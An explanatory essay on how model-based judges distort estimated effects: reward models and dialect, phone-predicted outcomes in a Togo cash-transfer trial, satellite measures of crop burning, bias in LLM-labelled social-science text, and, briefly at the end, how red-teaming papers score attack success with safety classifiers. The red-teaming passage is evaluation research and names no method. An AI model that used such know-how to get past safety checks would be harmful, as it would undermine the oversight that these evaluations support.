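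When an edit might change a text's quality, only human judgements can show whether a reward model's preference is justified or an error. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's on texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models' preferences matched people's 4% less often, on average, on the African American Language texts.

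## Cash transfers in Togo and crop burning in India: outcomes predicted from phones and satellites

Development economists can also check a model's output by asking households how they are doing. But surveys of scattered villages are slow and expensive, while phone companies and satellites continuously collect data on almost everyone. Many economists therefore survey a small sample, train a model to predict the surveyed outcome from phone records or satellite images, and use its predictions as the outcome for everyone in an experiment.

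In Togo, researchers measured the results of one randomised experiment both ways.

### The payments and the survey

In November 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government and the charity GiveDirectly began paying poor people in rural areas through a programme called Novissi. Women received about $15.50 a month and men about $13, for five months. Applicants had to be registered voters in one of the country's 100 poorest cantons (small districts). A model then estimated their consumption from phone records, and the programme paid those estimated to be living on less than $1.25 a day.

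In *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023) evaluated the payments with a randomised trial of 49,083 eligible people. The 27,673 people in the treatment group received their money immediately. The 21,410 in the control group received the same total from June 2021, and nobody told them about it in advance.

In May 2021, before the control arm had received anything, interviewers from Togo's statistics institute called 24,294 of the participants' numbers and obtained 9,511 usable interviews. The interviewers did not know which arm a person was in and did not mention the programme until the end of the call. Response rates did not differ significantly between the arms.

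According to the survey, the payments raised food security by 0.06 standard deviations, mental health by 0.07 and people's view of their own economic status by 0.04. These effects are small, since a gain of 0.06 on a bell curve moves a person from the 50th percentile to just past the 52nd. The evidence for the first two is strong, but the effect on perceived status has a p-value of 0.074, and adjusting for the seven outcomes tested weakens the evidence further. The survey is an imperfect standard, because people report on themselves and only 39% of the numbers called produced a usable interview, but it is the trial's best measure of these outcomes.

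### The same experiment in phone records

Togo's two phone companies supplied records of when people called, texted or used mobile data, whom they contacted and which cell towers they used. The researchers turned these into 824 features per person, such as the number of active days, contacts and regions visited. They then trained models in two ways, each representing a way to spend less on surveys.

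In the first regime, researchers can survey people only before the programme starts. The researchers trained models on survey responses collected from about 8,900 people in September 2020 and on those people's phone records from the preceding six months. They then applied the models to phone records from the payment period and compared the predictions for the treated and control arms.

In the second regime, researchers can survey only a fraction of the participants, and only afterwards. Models trained on the May 2021 survey and phone records from the payment period predicted outcomes for everyone. Both comparisons cover 48,759 people, about five times as many as the survey.

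The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets. Accuracy is R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions explain.

| Outcome | Survey effect | Phone effect, first regime | Accuracy | Phone effect, second regime | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food security | 0.064 (0.022) | −0.003 (0.016) | 0.2% | 0.005 (0.013) | 0.8% |
| Perceived status | 0.040 (0.022) | −0.013 (0.013) | 3.4% | 0.001 (0.017) | 0.8% |
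| Mental health | 0.072 (0.019) | – | – | 0.028 (0.017) | 0.2% |
| Health-care access | 0.010 (0.023) | – | – | 0.021 (0.015) | 0.7% |
| All seven indices combined | 0.061 (0.023) | – | – | 0.015 (0.015) | 2.6% |

The dashes mark outcomes that the September 2020 survey did not cover.

An estimate near zero can be compatible with a small positive effect, so Aiken and colleagues also tested whether the phone and survey estimates differ. The estimates for food security differ, with p-values of 0.016 in the first regime and 0.021 in the second. For perceived status in the second regime, the p-value is 0.16, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the phone-based method missed the effect on food security, and weaker evidence that it missed effects on the other outcomes.

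Three phone-based estimates differed from zero by the researchers' tests. Two of them, from the second regime, were increases of 0.028 in mental health (p = 0.053) and 0.021 in health-care access (p = 0.076). The mental health estimate has the same sign as the survey effect but is less than half its size. For health-care access, the survey effect was close to zero. Neither result strongly supports the method, because the accuracies were below 1% and the estimates were less than two standard errors from zero.

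The third exception concerns the proxy means test, a rough estimate of a person's consumption in dollars a day from twelve household characteristics. In the first regime, the phone-based estimate of the effect on this measure was −0.7 cents a day, with a standard error of 0.2 cents. The survey estimate was +0.2 cents with a standard error of 1.2, so it doesn't rule out a drop that small. But the payments are unlikely to have made people poorer. More likely, they changed people's phone use in a way that the model, trained before the payments, associated with slightly poorer people.

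### Why the researchers left out mobile money

The payments reached people as mobile money, a balance held on a phone account. A treated person's records showed a deposit every month whether or not the money helped them. Mobile-money use was an important predictor of wealth in earlier work in Togo, so a model with access to these records could have scored treated people as better off just because they had received the payment. That extreme form of arm-dependent error would have looked like a successful replication of the survey.

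Aiken and colleagues left mobile-money records out of their main analysis for this reason. To show how much these records would have revealed, they trained a model to predict from phone records which study arm each person was in. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.998 with the mobile-money records and between 0.515 and 0.522 without them.

The remaining records still showed effects of the programme. Treated people used their phones on more days (0.064 standard deviations), contacted more people (0.033) and travelled through more regions (0.049). Of the 824 features, 180 differed between the arms at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 41. These differences are too small to show who was paid, but they are measurable as averages over nearly 49,000 people. The models failed to predict better food security from these changes in phone use.

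Some of that change may have been unrelated to welfare, since people with more cash can buy more airtime. A model whose predictions depended heavily on it could have overstated the benefits. Excluding the mobile-money records removes the most obvious direct link between the payment and the score, but others may remain.

### The journal version

The 2025 version of the paper, *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues), reaches the same main conclusion, that effects estimated from predictions alone are generally not statistically significant. It also reports that combining the predictions with outcomes collected after the payments produces estimates similar to those from the survey. This still requires the kind of survey that the phone data were meant to replace, though perhaps a smaller one.

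The individual figures changed little between the 2023 draft and the journal version. J-PAL, a network of development economists, summarizes the journal version in *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys to Evaluate the Impact*, which gives the same three survey effects as the draft. It puts the phone-based effects at 0.030 for mental health and 0.031 for health-care access, where the draft has 0.028 and 0.021. Both the summary and the draft's discussion list financial inclusion among the outcomes that improved, but the draft's estimate for it is 0.007 with a standard error of 0.021, which is no evidence of an effect. The first regime's estimates of −0.003 and −0.013 come from the draft, as J-PAL reports only that this regime showed no meaningful effects.

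### How a predictor can rank people well and miss an effect

A model that can tell a poor person from a slightly less poor one seems as if it should notice when a person becomes less poor. Reich (2026), in *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis*, explains why it may not. The argument splits a person's outcome at a given time into parts:

outcome = α + μ + γT + ε

Here α is the population average and μ is the person's stable difference from it, which might reflect living in a richer district. T is 1 if the person is treated and 0 if not, γ is the true effect, and ε is the part that fluctuates over time. A model's prediction captures each part to some degree:

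prediction = α + η_μ·μ + η_T·γT + η_ε·ε + ν

Each η is 1 if the model captures that part fully and 0 if it misses it, and ν is noise. Because treatment is random, it is unrelated to μ, ε and ν, so the difference between the two arms' average predictions is η_T·γ. Of the η's, only η_T affects the judged effect, but the model's accuracy depends mostly on whichever part varies most between people.

Choosing the more accurate of two models can mean choosing the one that can't detect the treatment effect. In Reich's simulations, the stable differences have a standard deviation of 1,400, the fluctuations have one of 600, and the true effect is 200. A model that perfectly captures only the stable differences would explain 84% of the variation between untreated people, but its judged effect would be zero. One that fully captures only the fluctuations and the treatment effect would give the correct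 judged effect of 200, while explaining only 16% of that variation.

Real models probably rely more on stable differences between people, because these are often large and easy to learn. A phone model can predict consumption partly from where a person lives, which a cash payment doesn't change. Reich also gives the example of a model that predicts a farmer's harvest from last season's harvest. Its predictions could be very accurate, but they could never reflect the effect of this season's training course.

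To measure η_T directly, researchers need true outcomes from both arms of an experiment, and with those they have little need for the predictions. Reich proposes a substitute that requires only untreated people whose outcomes were measured twice. Researchers fit a line relating the change in each person's prediction to the change in their actual outcome. The slope, which is how much the prediction moves when the outcome moves by one unit, estimates η_ε. If the model has learned only stable differences between people, the slope is zero, even if the model looks accurate in a single survey.

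Using this slope in place of η_T assumes that a model's predictions respond to a treatment about as well as they respond to ordinary ups and downs. Reich calls this a conjecture. It is more plausible than assuming that overall accuracy carries over, but a monthly deposit may change a person's phone use differently than a good harvest would, even if both make the person equally better off. Because of this possible difference, a high slope is only encouraging, though a slope near zero is still a strong warning.

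### Which explanation fits Togo

Reich names the Togo trial as one of the cases that motivated the theory but tests the theory only on synthetic data. Some of the trial's results fit the theory well. The phone models best predicted the proxy means test, with an accuracy of 14.3% in the first regime and 4.9% in the second. This measure consists largely of stable characteristics and also follows geography. Aiken and colleagues found that the ratio of its variation between cantons to its variation within them was between 8 and 15, compared with about 1.3 to 2.1 for the other outcomes. Cell-tower locations had been critical for predicting poverty in their earlier work. The phone models were therefore best at predicting something that a few months of small payments were unlikely to change, and according to the survey, the payments didn't change it.

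A simpler explanation may be enough for food security. The models explained less than 1% of the variation in it, so their predictions contained almost no information about either stable differences between people or changes.

Prediction was so weak partly because the people in the trial were all poor, and most models separate rich from poor across a whole country more easily than they separate degrees of poverty within one group. The correlation between predicted and actual poverty was 0.46 in earlier work with a national sample from Togo, 0.38 among phone users in the 100 poorest cantons and about 0.25 among the trial's participants. But this can't be the only reason, because within the same group the models did much better on the proxy means test than on food security.

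Noise in the survey answers could also limit accuracy. Aiken and colleagues doubt that it matters much, because the survey was precise enough to detect effects. That argument is weak, since noise largely averages out over thousands of interviews but still makes each answer hard to predict. They also argue, more convincingly, that the models couldn't identify who had been treated either, even though the researchers knew that without error.

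Alternatively, phone use may reflect long-term wealth, such as whether someone owns a smartphone, more than whether the family ate well last week. The trial can't settle this, but earlier studies found that phone use changes sharply after short-term shocks, so phone records might capture short-term changes in living conditions in other settings.

Even with accurate predictions, two further difficulties would remain: the effects were small, and the relation between phone use and poverty changes over time. By comparison, a much larger cash transfer in Kenya had raised both food security and psychological well-being by 0.26 standard deviations. The model trained before the payments explained only 3.0% of the variation in the proxy means test during the payment period, compared with 4.9% for the model trained on data from that period. This drift can help explain why the first regime failed, but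 not why the second did, since the second had fresh training data.

Aiken and colleagues tried several fixes. They used only the two weeks of records after each person registered, or changes in phone use instead of levels, or only the features that differed between the arms. They also trained and tested models on the northern region of Savanes alone, where the survey effects were larger. None of these fixes made food security predictable or recovered the survey effects. They cite preliminary results from a cash-transfer programme in Haiti, where phone-based estimates of food security were also too noisy to detect an effect.

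### Crop burning and the two-step method

In the first regime, the researchers used a two-step method that is standard in economics. Researchers first train a model on a sample where the outcome is known, then apply it to the experiment and compare the average predictions in the two arms. For *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (2024, revised June 2026), Rambachan, Singh and Viviano surveyed leading general-interest economics journals from 2015 to 2024. Half the papers with remotely sensed outcomes used this method explicitly, and the other half followed a similar logic without an explicit formula. Rambachan and colleagues prove that the method shrinks the estimated effects even when the measuring instrument works equally well everywhere.

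One of their applications is an experiment in India in which farmers received contracts that paid them not to burn their fields. Surveyors can see evidence of burning on the ground only in the short window between harvest and tilling, and they could not time their random spot checks to match it. Satellite images cover every field, so the experimenters used the spot checks to link the images to burning, then used the images to compare the arms.

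To see where the shrinkage comes from, suppose a program flags a satellite image as burned with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9, and that half the fields in the training sample had burned. A flagged field in that sample has a 90% chance of having burned and an unflagged one a 10% chance, so the model learns to predict 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose also that contracts reduce burning from 55% to 45% of fields. The figures are invented:

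| Per 1,000 fields | Control | Contracts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields that burned | 550 | 450 | −100 |
| Fields flagged | 540 | 460 | −80 |
| Sum of predicted probabilities | 532 | 468 | −64 |

The true effect is 10 points. Counting flags gives an estimate of 8 points, which is the usual shrinkage when a pass/fail judge has these error rates in both arms. Averaging the predicted probabilities gives an estimate of 6.4 points.

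Probabilities do worse because they shrink the effect a second time. When a contract stops a field from burning, the chance of a flag falls by 0.8, and losing the flag lowers the prediction by only 0.8, from 0.9 to 0.1, so the prediction falls by an average of 0.64. Hedging pulls every field's prediction towards the average of the training sample, which shrinks the difference between the two arms. The hedged predictions are still the right ones for guessing whether a single field burned, since a flag is sometimes wrong.

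The shrinkage also depends on how common burning was in the training sample. If only 10% of those fields had burned, a flagged field would have a 50% chance of having burned and an unflagged field about a 1% chance. In the same experiment, the same program would then estimate the 10-point effect as 3.9 points. Rambachan and colleagues show that the shrinkage remains even when units are randomly assigned to the training sample or the experiment.

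When the two samples are alike, the shrinkage factor is roughly the model's R², which is 0.64 in the table's example. In Togo's second regime, R² for food security was 0.008. If the same factor applies to a continuous index, a true effect of 0.064 would appear as 0.0005, or as about 0.006 if the researchers rescaled the predictions to have a standard deviation of one. Both are below the standard error of 0.013. So the observed 0.005 is about what a weak predictor would produce, even with no other fault in the phone data.

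An average over different kinds of places can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the contracts cut burning by 10 points in one half of a region and raise it by 6 points in the other, so the true average is a cut of 2 points. Suppose also that the two-step method multiplies the effect by 0.2 in the first half, where cloud makes the images poor, and by 0.8 in the second, where the images are good. The estimates are then a cut of 2 points and a rise of 4.8, which average to a rise of 1.4 points.

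### Outcomes that cause the measurement

The two-step method assumes that a given image implies the same chance of burning in every sample and every arm. If 90% of flagged fields in the training data burned, it assumes that a flagged field in the experiment also has a 90% chance of having burned. This assumption is false in the example, where 92% of flagged control fields burned (495 of 540), compared with 88% of flagged contract fields (405 of 460). The model predicts 90% for both, so it understates burning in the control arm and overstates it in the contract arm. The same happens with unflagged fields. These errors arise even though the satellite is equally accurate in both arms, because a flag is weaker evidence of burning where burning is rarer.

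The assumption suits a different kind of measurement, one made before the outcome. Economists may use people's earnings one year after a training course to predict what they will earn ten years after it. If the course affects later earnings only through early earnings, then people with the same early earnings have the same prospects with or without the course, and a model of those prospects applies to both groups. Such a measurement is called a surrogate, and the criteria for a good surrogate concern this causal chain.

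In a satellite image the causal order is reversed, because the fire blackens the field and so changes the image. Burned fields should therefore look alike in the training sample and the experiment, and so should unburned fields. Rambachan and colleagues call this measurement stability, meaning that among fields with the same outcome and the same treatment, the images have the same distribution in both samples. They regard it as plausible when one satellite covers both samples and the season, soil and land use are similar. Under this assumption, burning can still be more common in one sample than in the other, and contracts can work better in one of them.

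Their estimator follows from this. With a yes/no outcome, and with H standing for any number computed from the image, it is

true effect = (average H of treated fields − average H of control fields) ÷ (average H of burned fields − average H of unburned fields)

The numerator comes from the experiment and the denominator from the training sample. If H is the flag, the numerator is −0.08 and the denominator is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the estimate is −0.10, the true effect. If H is the predicted probability, the numerator is −0.064. In the training sample, the average prediction is 0.82 for burned fields and 0.18 for unburned ones, so the denominator is 0.64 and the estimate is again −0.10. When H is the flag, the estimator is the equal-error formula for a pass/fail judge, solved for the true effect.

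Any H should give the same answer, so researchers can test the method's assumptions by comparing two ways of summarising the images. If the estimated effects clearly differ, at least one assumption is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because an error that affects both summaries equally would go unnoticed. The method also becomes unreliable when the images barely distinguish burned from unburned fields, because the estimate's denominator is then close to zero and a little noise there changes the estimate a lot. With useless images, the two-step method instead predicts the same value for every field and produces a precise estimate of zero effect, so nothing warns researchers of the problem.

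If the training sample contains no treated fields, researchers must also assume that the contracts change the images only by changing whether farmers burn. A contract that led farmers to clear their straw by machine could violate this assumption if cleared fields look different from above than other unburned fields. The result would be arm-dependent error, and researchers could not estimate its size from the training sample. If the training sample includes both treated and untreated fields, researchers don't need the assumption, because they can estimate how burned and unburned fields look in each arm separately. Neither approach requires outcomes from the experiment itself, whereas prediction-powered inference corrects predictions using outcomes observed in both arms.

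Rambachan and colleagues estimate that the two-step method understates the effect of the contracts in the crop-burning experiment by 47%. A real reduction of 10 points would then appear as 5.3, which could change whether a government considers the contracts worth their cost. The 47% figure depends on their assumptions, because nobody has a complete record of which fields in the experiment burned. Their new method can be checked more firmly on a programme of biometrically authenticated payments in India, because researchers measured household poverty in the experiment itself. The new estimates were close to those from the measured outcomes.

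The assumptions are harder to defend for phone records than for satellite images. Burned soil reflects light the same way from year to year, but people's phone habits change, as the drift in Togo showed. Cash can also alter phone use, most clearly the use of mobile money, without altering food security. Even if the assumptions held, models with an accuracy below 1% would bring the estimator's denominator so close to zero that the corrected effect would be too uncertain to use.

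### Housing in Kenya

Huang (2021), in *Essays in Development Economics*, evaluated a cash-transfer programme in western Kenya entirely from high-resolution satellite images, analysed with a deep-learning model. According to Aiken and colleagues, the estimated effects on housing quality were similar to those from surveys, though noisier.

Families in Kenya received about $1,000 at once, while people in Togo received between $65 and $78 over five months. A sum as large as Kenya's can pay for a new roof, which is visible from above. The Kenya model therefore had to recognise a physical change in the houses, whereas the Togo models had to infer hunger or distress from calling patterns. In Reich's terms, a satellite model of housing could have a high η_T because a renovated house looks like a better house whether or not a cash transfer paid for the work.

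In Uganda, where the treatment was an extension of the electricity grid, satellite estimates of wealth were also in a similar range to estimates from household surveys. But Reich cites the same research as a case where the predictions varied less than the true values, which biases the estimated effect towards zero.

These studies can't show which difference from Togo mattered most, because the payment, the outcome and the data source all changed together. The agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because the Kenyan estimates are noisy and their wide confidence intervals are compatible with considerable shrinkage.

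## Research findings based on text labelled by language models

Many questions in social science depend on whether two sets of texts differ. A political scientist may ask whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. An experimenter may ask whether people who have read about a social problem write about it with more concern than people who haven't. Research assistants used to read and label such texts. Now a researcher can describe the category in a prompt, have a language model label every text, and test whether the label is more common in one group.

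When a language model labels the texts in a study, the model is the judge and the two groups of texts are the arms. Outside experiments, researchers don't assign the groups at random, so a difference between them may not be causal, but the judge's errors distort it in the same way as they would a causal effect. The researcher also chooses the judge, and can get a new set of labels in minutes by rewording the prompt. Schwitter, Bach and Klamm warn in *Text as Data and Causal Inference in Sociology* (2026) that it is tempting to try several ways of turning text into labels until one gives a significant result.

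### The LLM hacking study

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong finding. They call this "LLM hacking" even when the researcher acts in good faith.

The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, such as identifying the stance of a tweet or the topic of a manifesto sentence. Eighteen language models labelled the texts using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. About half of the groupings used information that came with the data, such as the sex of a text's author, and the rest were based on whether a text contained a particular keyword.

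For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with the human labels and with each set of model labels, counting a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.05. The table gives the average error rates for the models with the lowest and highest overall risk, and for random labels.

| Error | Human labels show | Model labels show | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
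| False positive (Type I) | no significant difference | a significant difference | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed effect (Type II) | a significant difference | no significant difference | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Wrong sign (Type S) | a significant difference | a significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Wrong size (Type M) | a significant difference | the right direction but a different size | off by 41% on average | off by 77% on average | – |

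Baumann and colleagues combine the first three rows into one figure, giving equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. By this measure, the risk of a wrong conclusion was 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for the small Llama model, barely below the 53% for random labels. The share of published findings that are wrong would depend on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. If half were true, about a third of GPT-4o's significant results would be false positives or have the wrong sign.

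The risk also varied by task. It was as low as 5% for detecting humour, but for some models it exceeded 65% on tasks such as classifying the political ideology of tweets or the way a text frames an issue. Larger models did better, but with diminishing gains. Llama's risk fell only from 37% to 32% between the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o is now more than two years old, and current models probably make fewer of these errors, but the study can't show how many fewer.

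### Ordinary choices and deliberate ones

The 31% applies to a researcher who picks a model and prompt without looking at the results. Baumann and colleagues also tested whether a researcher who wanted a particular wrong answer could get it by choosing the right combination of model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference. For 98.1% of the real differences, at least one combination hid the effect, and for 68.3%, at least one reversed it.

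These percentages are so high partly because each task had at least 90 combinations to choose from. If each combination had only the 5% false-positive rate that a significance test allows, 90 independent attempts would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time, though the real attempts were not independent because they used the same texts. With only the seven best models, at least one combination gave a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no difference, and at least one missed the effect for 68.1% of those with a difference. Some combination almost always gave the right answer too, so a reader who sees a single result can't tell whether the researcher searched for it.

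Changing the prompt alone can considerably change a model's labels. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, a 2026 study of bias in model labelling, the share of posts that the model Mistral labelled as opposing abortion ranged from 37.1% to 53.9% depending on the prompt. The share was 67.5% in the human labels. Comparing prompts would have revealed that Mistral's labels were unstable, but not that every prompt gave too low a share. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues in which different models labelled the texts of fourteen published studies. The models agreed only moderately, and changing the model sometimes changed whether a result was significant.

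Published research often gives readers little information for judging these choices. For *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched eight leading journals and found 27 papers that used language models to measure a concept, in a total of 50 tasks. In 29 tasks the researchers named the concept in only a word or short phrase, without defining it, and for eight they reported no validation. Some validation samples were tiny, such as 50 posts out of 68,000.

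To limit the search, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers publish their full analysis plan, including the prompt, and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this on two questions with known answers: how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none), and how often the second of two ordinary days in a food diary had fewer calories (half the time). When a prompt and its settings gave a false result on one model, the next model did not reproduce it in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. In a preregistered test on a new model, six of seven false results did not carry over.

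The diary figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A result counted as false if the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. Random choices would reach 53 about 31% of the time, so a false result that arose by chance would fail to repeat about 69% of the time. The 72.7% may therefore reflect chance results more than carefully tuned prompts. The protocol also can't detect an error that both the old and the new model make.

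### Why accurate labels still gave wrong conclusions

In one task with 489 essays, Baumann and colleagues found cases where the labels had a weighted F1 score of 93% but the risk of a wrong conclusion was 50%. (Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the categories, giving common categories more weight.) This can happen when a category is rare. If 5% of essays have a label and a model never assigns it, the model's weighted F1 is still about 93%. An analysis of the model's labels would never show a false difference but would miss every real one, which gives a risk of 50%.

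A model that labels texts accurately can still produce misleading results if its errors differ between the groups. Suppose each group has 5,000 texts, 1,500 of which truly have the label, and the model labels 96% of the texts in each group correctly. In the first group, it adds the label to 150 texts by mistake and misses 50, so it labels 1,600 in total. In the second, it adds 50 and misses 150, so it labels 1,400. The model's labels then show a difference of four percentage points with a p-value of about 0.00001, although the true rate is 30% in both groups.

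Baumann and colleagues found signs of such patterned errors. On several tasks, labels from some models led to more wrong conclusions than labels with the same F1 score but purely random errors. In a regression predicting which conclusions would be wrong, all the predictors together explained only 15% of the total variation. F1 accounted for only 8% of that explained share, and the type of prompt for less than 1%. Detailed prompts and prompts with examples thus hardly reduced the risk of wrong conclusions on average, although rewording a prompt could still reverse an individual finding.

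The risk was highest for results near the significance threshold, where changing very few labels can alter the conclusion. If 300 of 1,000 texts in one group have a label and 340 of 1,000 in the other, the p-value is 0.055. If the model applies the label to three more texts in the second group, the p-value falls to 0.04 and the result becomes significant. Where the p-value from human labels was close to 0.05, the false-positive rate approached 70%.

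A second team of human labellers would also move some of these results across the significance threshold, so the 31% doesn't measure how much worse models are than people. But error rates were substantial even for p-values far from 0.05, where a few changed labels could not explain them.

### What 100 human labels can and cannot do

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a sample of human labels to reduce these errors. The simplest was to discard the model's labels and analyse only the texts people had labelled. With 100 human labels, this gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% when they used model labels alone or mixed them with human labels without correction. They summarise this as 100 human labels outperforming 100,000 model labels. More model labels would not help, because they would not remove the bias.

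That comparison covers only false positives, which a method can avoid by rarely finding any effect. Random labels had a false-positive rate of 8% but missed 93% of the real effects. A small human-labelled sample also misses real effects, though less often. If 30% of the texts in one group have a label and 40% in the other, a study with 50 human-labelled texts per group would miss the difference about four times in five. With 500 per group, it would miss it about one time in twelve.

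With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk of error fell to about 20%, the best average result of any method tested. False positives were rare, so most of the remaining errors must be missed effects. But when researchers had only a very small human sample, adding labels from a strong model reduced the overall risk.

The study also tested two correction methods, Design-based Supervised Learning and Confidence-Driven Inference, which use the human labels to estimate and remove the model's bias. With as few as 100 human labels, Confidence-Driven Inference reduced the false positive rate to the intended 5%. But the corrections raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction. The uncorrected mixture looks better in this comparison than it is, because a method that declares many differences significant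 will find more of the real ones along with the false ones. The mixture may be suitable for a first search for promising leads, but not for claiming a new discovery.

### When model labels can go straight into a regression

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, set out the conditions under which a researcher can treat a model's labels as if they were human ones. They start from the label the researcher would assign after reading the text carefully, and define the model's error as its label minus that one. If the label is the outcome and the regression compares two groups, then

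estimated difference = true difference + (average error in group 1 − average error in group 2)

In the example with 5,000 texts per group, the average error is +2 points in the first group and −2 in the second, which produces the false difference of 4 points. The formula also covers the case where a judge that is equally accurate in both groups shrinks the measured difference because it misses more labels in the group that has more of them.

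The model's labels can therefore be used in this regression without correction only if the average error is the same in both groups, which overall accuracy doesn't establish. Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model is safe for every research question only if it reproduces the human label on every text. A less accurate model may be safe for a particular question, but the researcher needs human labels for a random sample of the texts to find out. The researcher can also use this sample to estimate the difference in average error and subtract it.

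They tested how much this matters using descriptions of bills from the US Congress, which trained people had already sorted by policy area. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, had a model label them, and revealed the human labels for 250 of them. Estimates from the model's labels alone were often substantially biased, and their 95% confidence intervals often missed the true value far more than 5% of the time. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased, and their intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Results were similar with 125 human labels.

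The corrected estimates were also always more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. This seems to conflict with Baumann and colleagues' finding that human labels alone did best on average. One likely reason is that adding model labels helps only if they are accurate enough, and a bill's policy area is probably easier to identify than a tweet's ideology. The studies also measured success differently. Ludwig and colleagues measured how far estimates were from the true value, while Baumann and colleagues counted wrong conclusions about statistical significance.

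Correction also makes the choice of prompt matter less, because every corrected analysis estimates the same quantity. Without it, the estimates can vary widely. When Ludwig and colleagues had five models label financial headlines as good or bad news with nine prompts each, the estimated relation between the labels and later stock returns changed in size and even in sign. (Here the label was the explanatory variable, for which the formula for the bias is more complicated.)

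The framework's second condition is that the model's training data must not overlap with the researcher's texts in a way that distorts the results. When given the first half of 10,000 bill descriptions, GPT-4o completed 344 of them word for word, so it had probably seen those in training. A random sample from a known collection meets the condition if the conclusions are only about that collection, but a model that has memorised old texts may do worse on new ones.

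### Letting a model propose what to measure

A language model can also suggest which differences to look for. In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) split the texts at random into two parts. A model reads the first part, with each text's group marked, and proposes themes on which the groups differ and a scale for each. A person then scores the second part on those scales without knowing which group each text belongs to, and the researchers compare the groups' average scores.

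Using new texts for the second step guards against differences that arose by chance in the first part. Human scoring guards against a model that applies a theme differently than a person would. For example, a model that counts every text about a vehicle as being about cars could find a difference in "cars" again in the new texts, even if the real difference is in boats.

The team tried the method on 200 abstracts of econometrics papers, which one member had sorted by whether they matched that person's research interests. After reading half of the sorted abstracts, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro sorted 86% of the other half correctly, compared with 71% for always guessing the larger group. It then proposed five themes, and another member scored the held-out abstracts on them.

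One theme was how far a paper dealt with individual people and markets rather than whole economies. Gemini had described the papers matching the person's interests as more microeconomic, and its scores for the held-out abstracts agreed, at 0.55 for the matching papers and 0.38 for the others on a scale from 0 to 3. The human scores differed in the opposite direction, at 0.55 for the matching papers and 0.89 for the others. Given the published standard errors, neither difference is large enough to be convincing on its own, and only one person did the human scoring. But if the researchers had relied on Gemini to check its own theme, they would have had no sign that the direction was in doubt.

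### The case for model labels, and the trouble with human ones

The main advantage of model labelling is scale. A model can classify thousands of posts or survey responses in minutes, work that once took a team of trained coders (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, 2026). Researchers can therefore study rare topics or small differences that a few hundred human labels would miss. For small projects the advantage can disappear, because writing and testing prompts also takes time. Labelling by hand can then still be cheaper, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026).

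On some tasks the models' labels are also very close to people's. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, some models had a weighted F1 of 96% when deciding whether tweets were relevant to a topic, although the risk of a wrong conclusion was 16%. The risk was lower for large differences between groups than for small ones. A researcher looking for a large difference on a clear-cut task, with a few hundred human labels as a check, has good reason to use a model.

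Human labels are also imperfect. In two of the 37 tasks, people judged whether online messages were polite, and their agreement was only 0.26 and 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha. Many other tasks had a single label per text, so nobody could measure agreement. Baumann and colleagues generally removed texts that labellers disagreed on and treated the remaining labels as free of error. Removing those texts probably left the models with easier texts than a real study would contain.

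The filtering also weakens one of their more surprising findings, that models were no safer on tasks where people agreed more. Agreement was perfect in all but five of the tasks for which they report it, so there was little variation to compare.

Researchers can influence human labels too, by choosing who does the labelling or changing the instructions. Baumann and colleagues consider large-scale manipulation of this kind impractical because it costs much more than rewording a prompt. Even without manipulation, a correction based on human labels can only bring the result closer to what those labellers would have found. Another team that labels politeness differently could reach a different conclusion from the same texts.

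Ludwig and colleagues object to avoiding the problem by defining the concept as whatever a given model outputs, because the concept would then change with every new model or prompt. For concepts without an agreed definition, they suggest studying where the model's labels differ from those of experts, which can help clarify what the researcher means to measure.

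## Attack success rates scored by safety classifiers

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and researchers test that training by red teaming, which means attacking the chatbot to get harmful answers anyway. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the attack works. A paper on a new attack typically reports a higher rate than older attacks achieved, and a paper on a new defence reports that it lowers the rate. The attack or defence is the treatment, and the property is whether the chatbot's answer is harmful.

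People rarely decide which answers count as successful attacks. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Of these, 39 used safety classifiers, which are models trained to recognise harmful text, 35 used prompted language models, 14 used lists of refusal phrases and 13 used human labels. Some papers combined several methods. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition. The attack success rate depends on the judge, so it is not an inherent characteristic of a model, as *When Scanners Lie* (2026) puts it.

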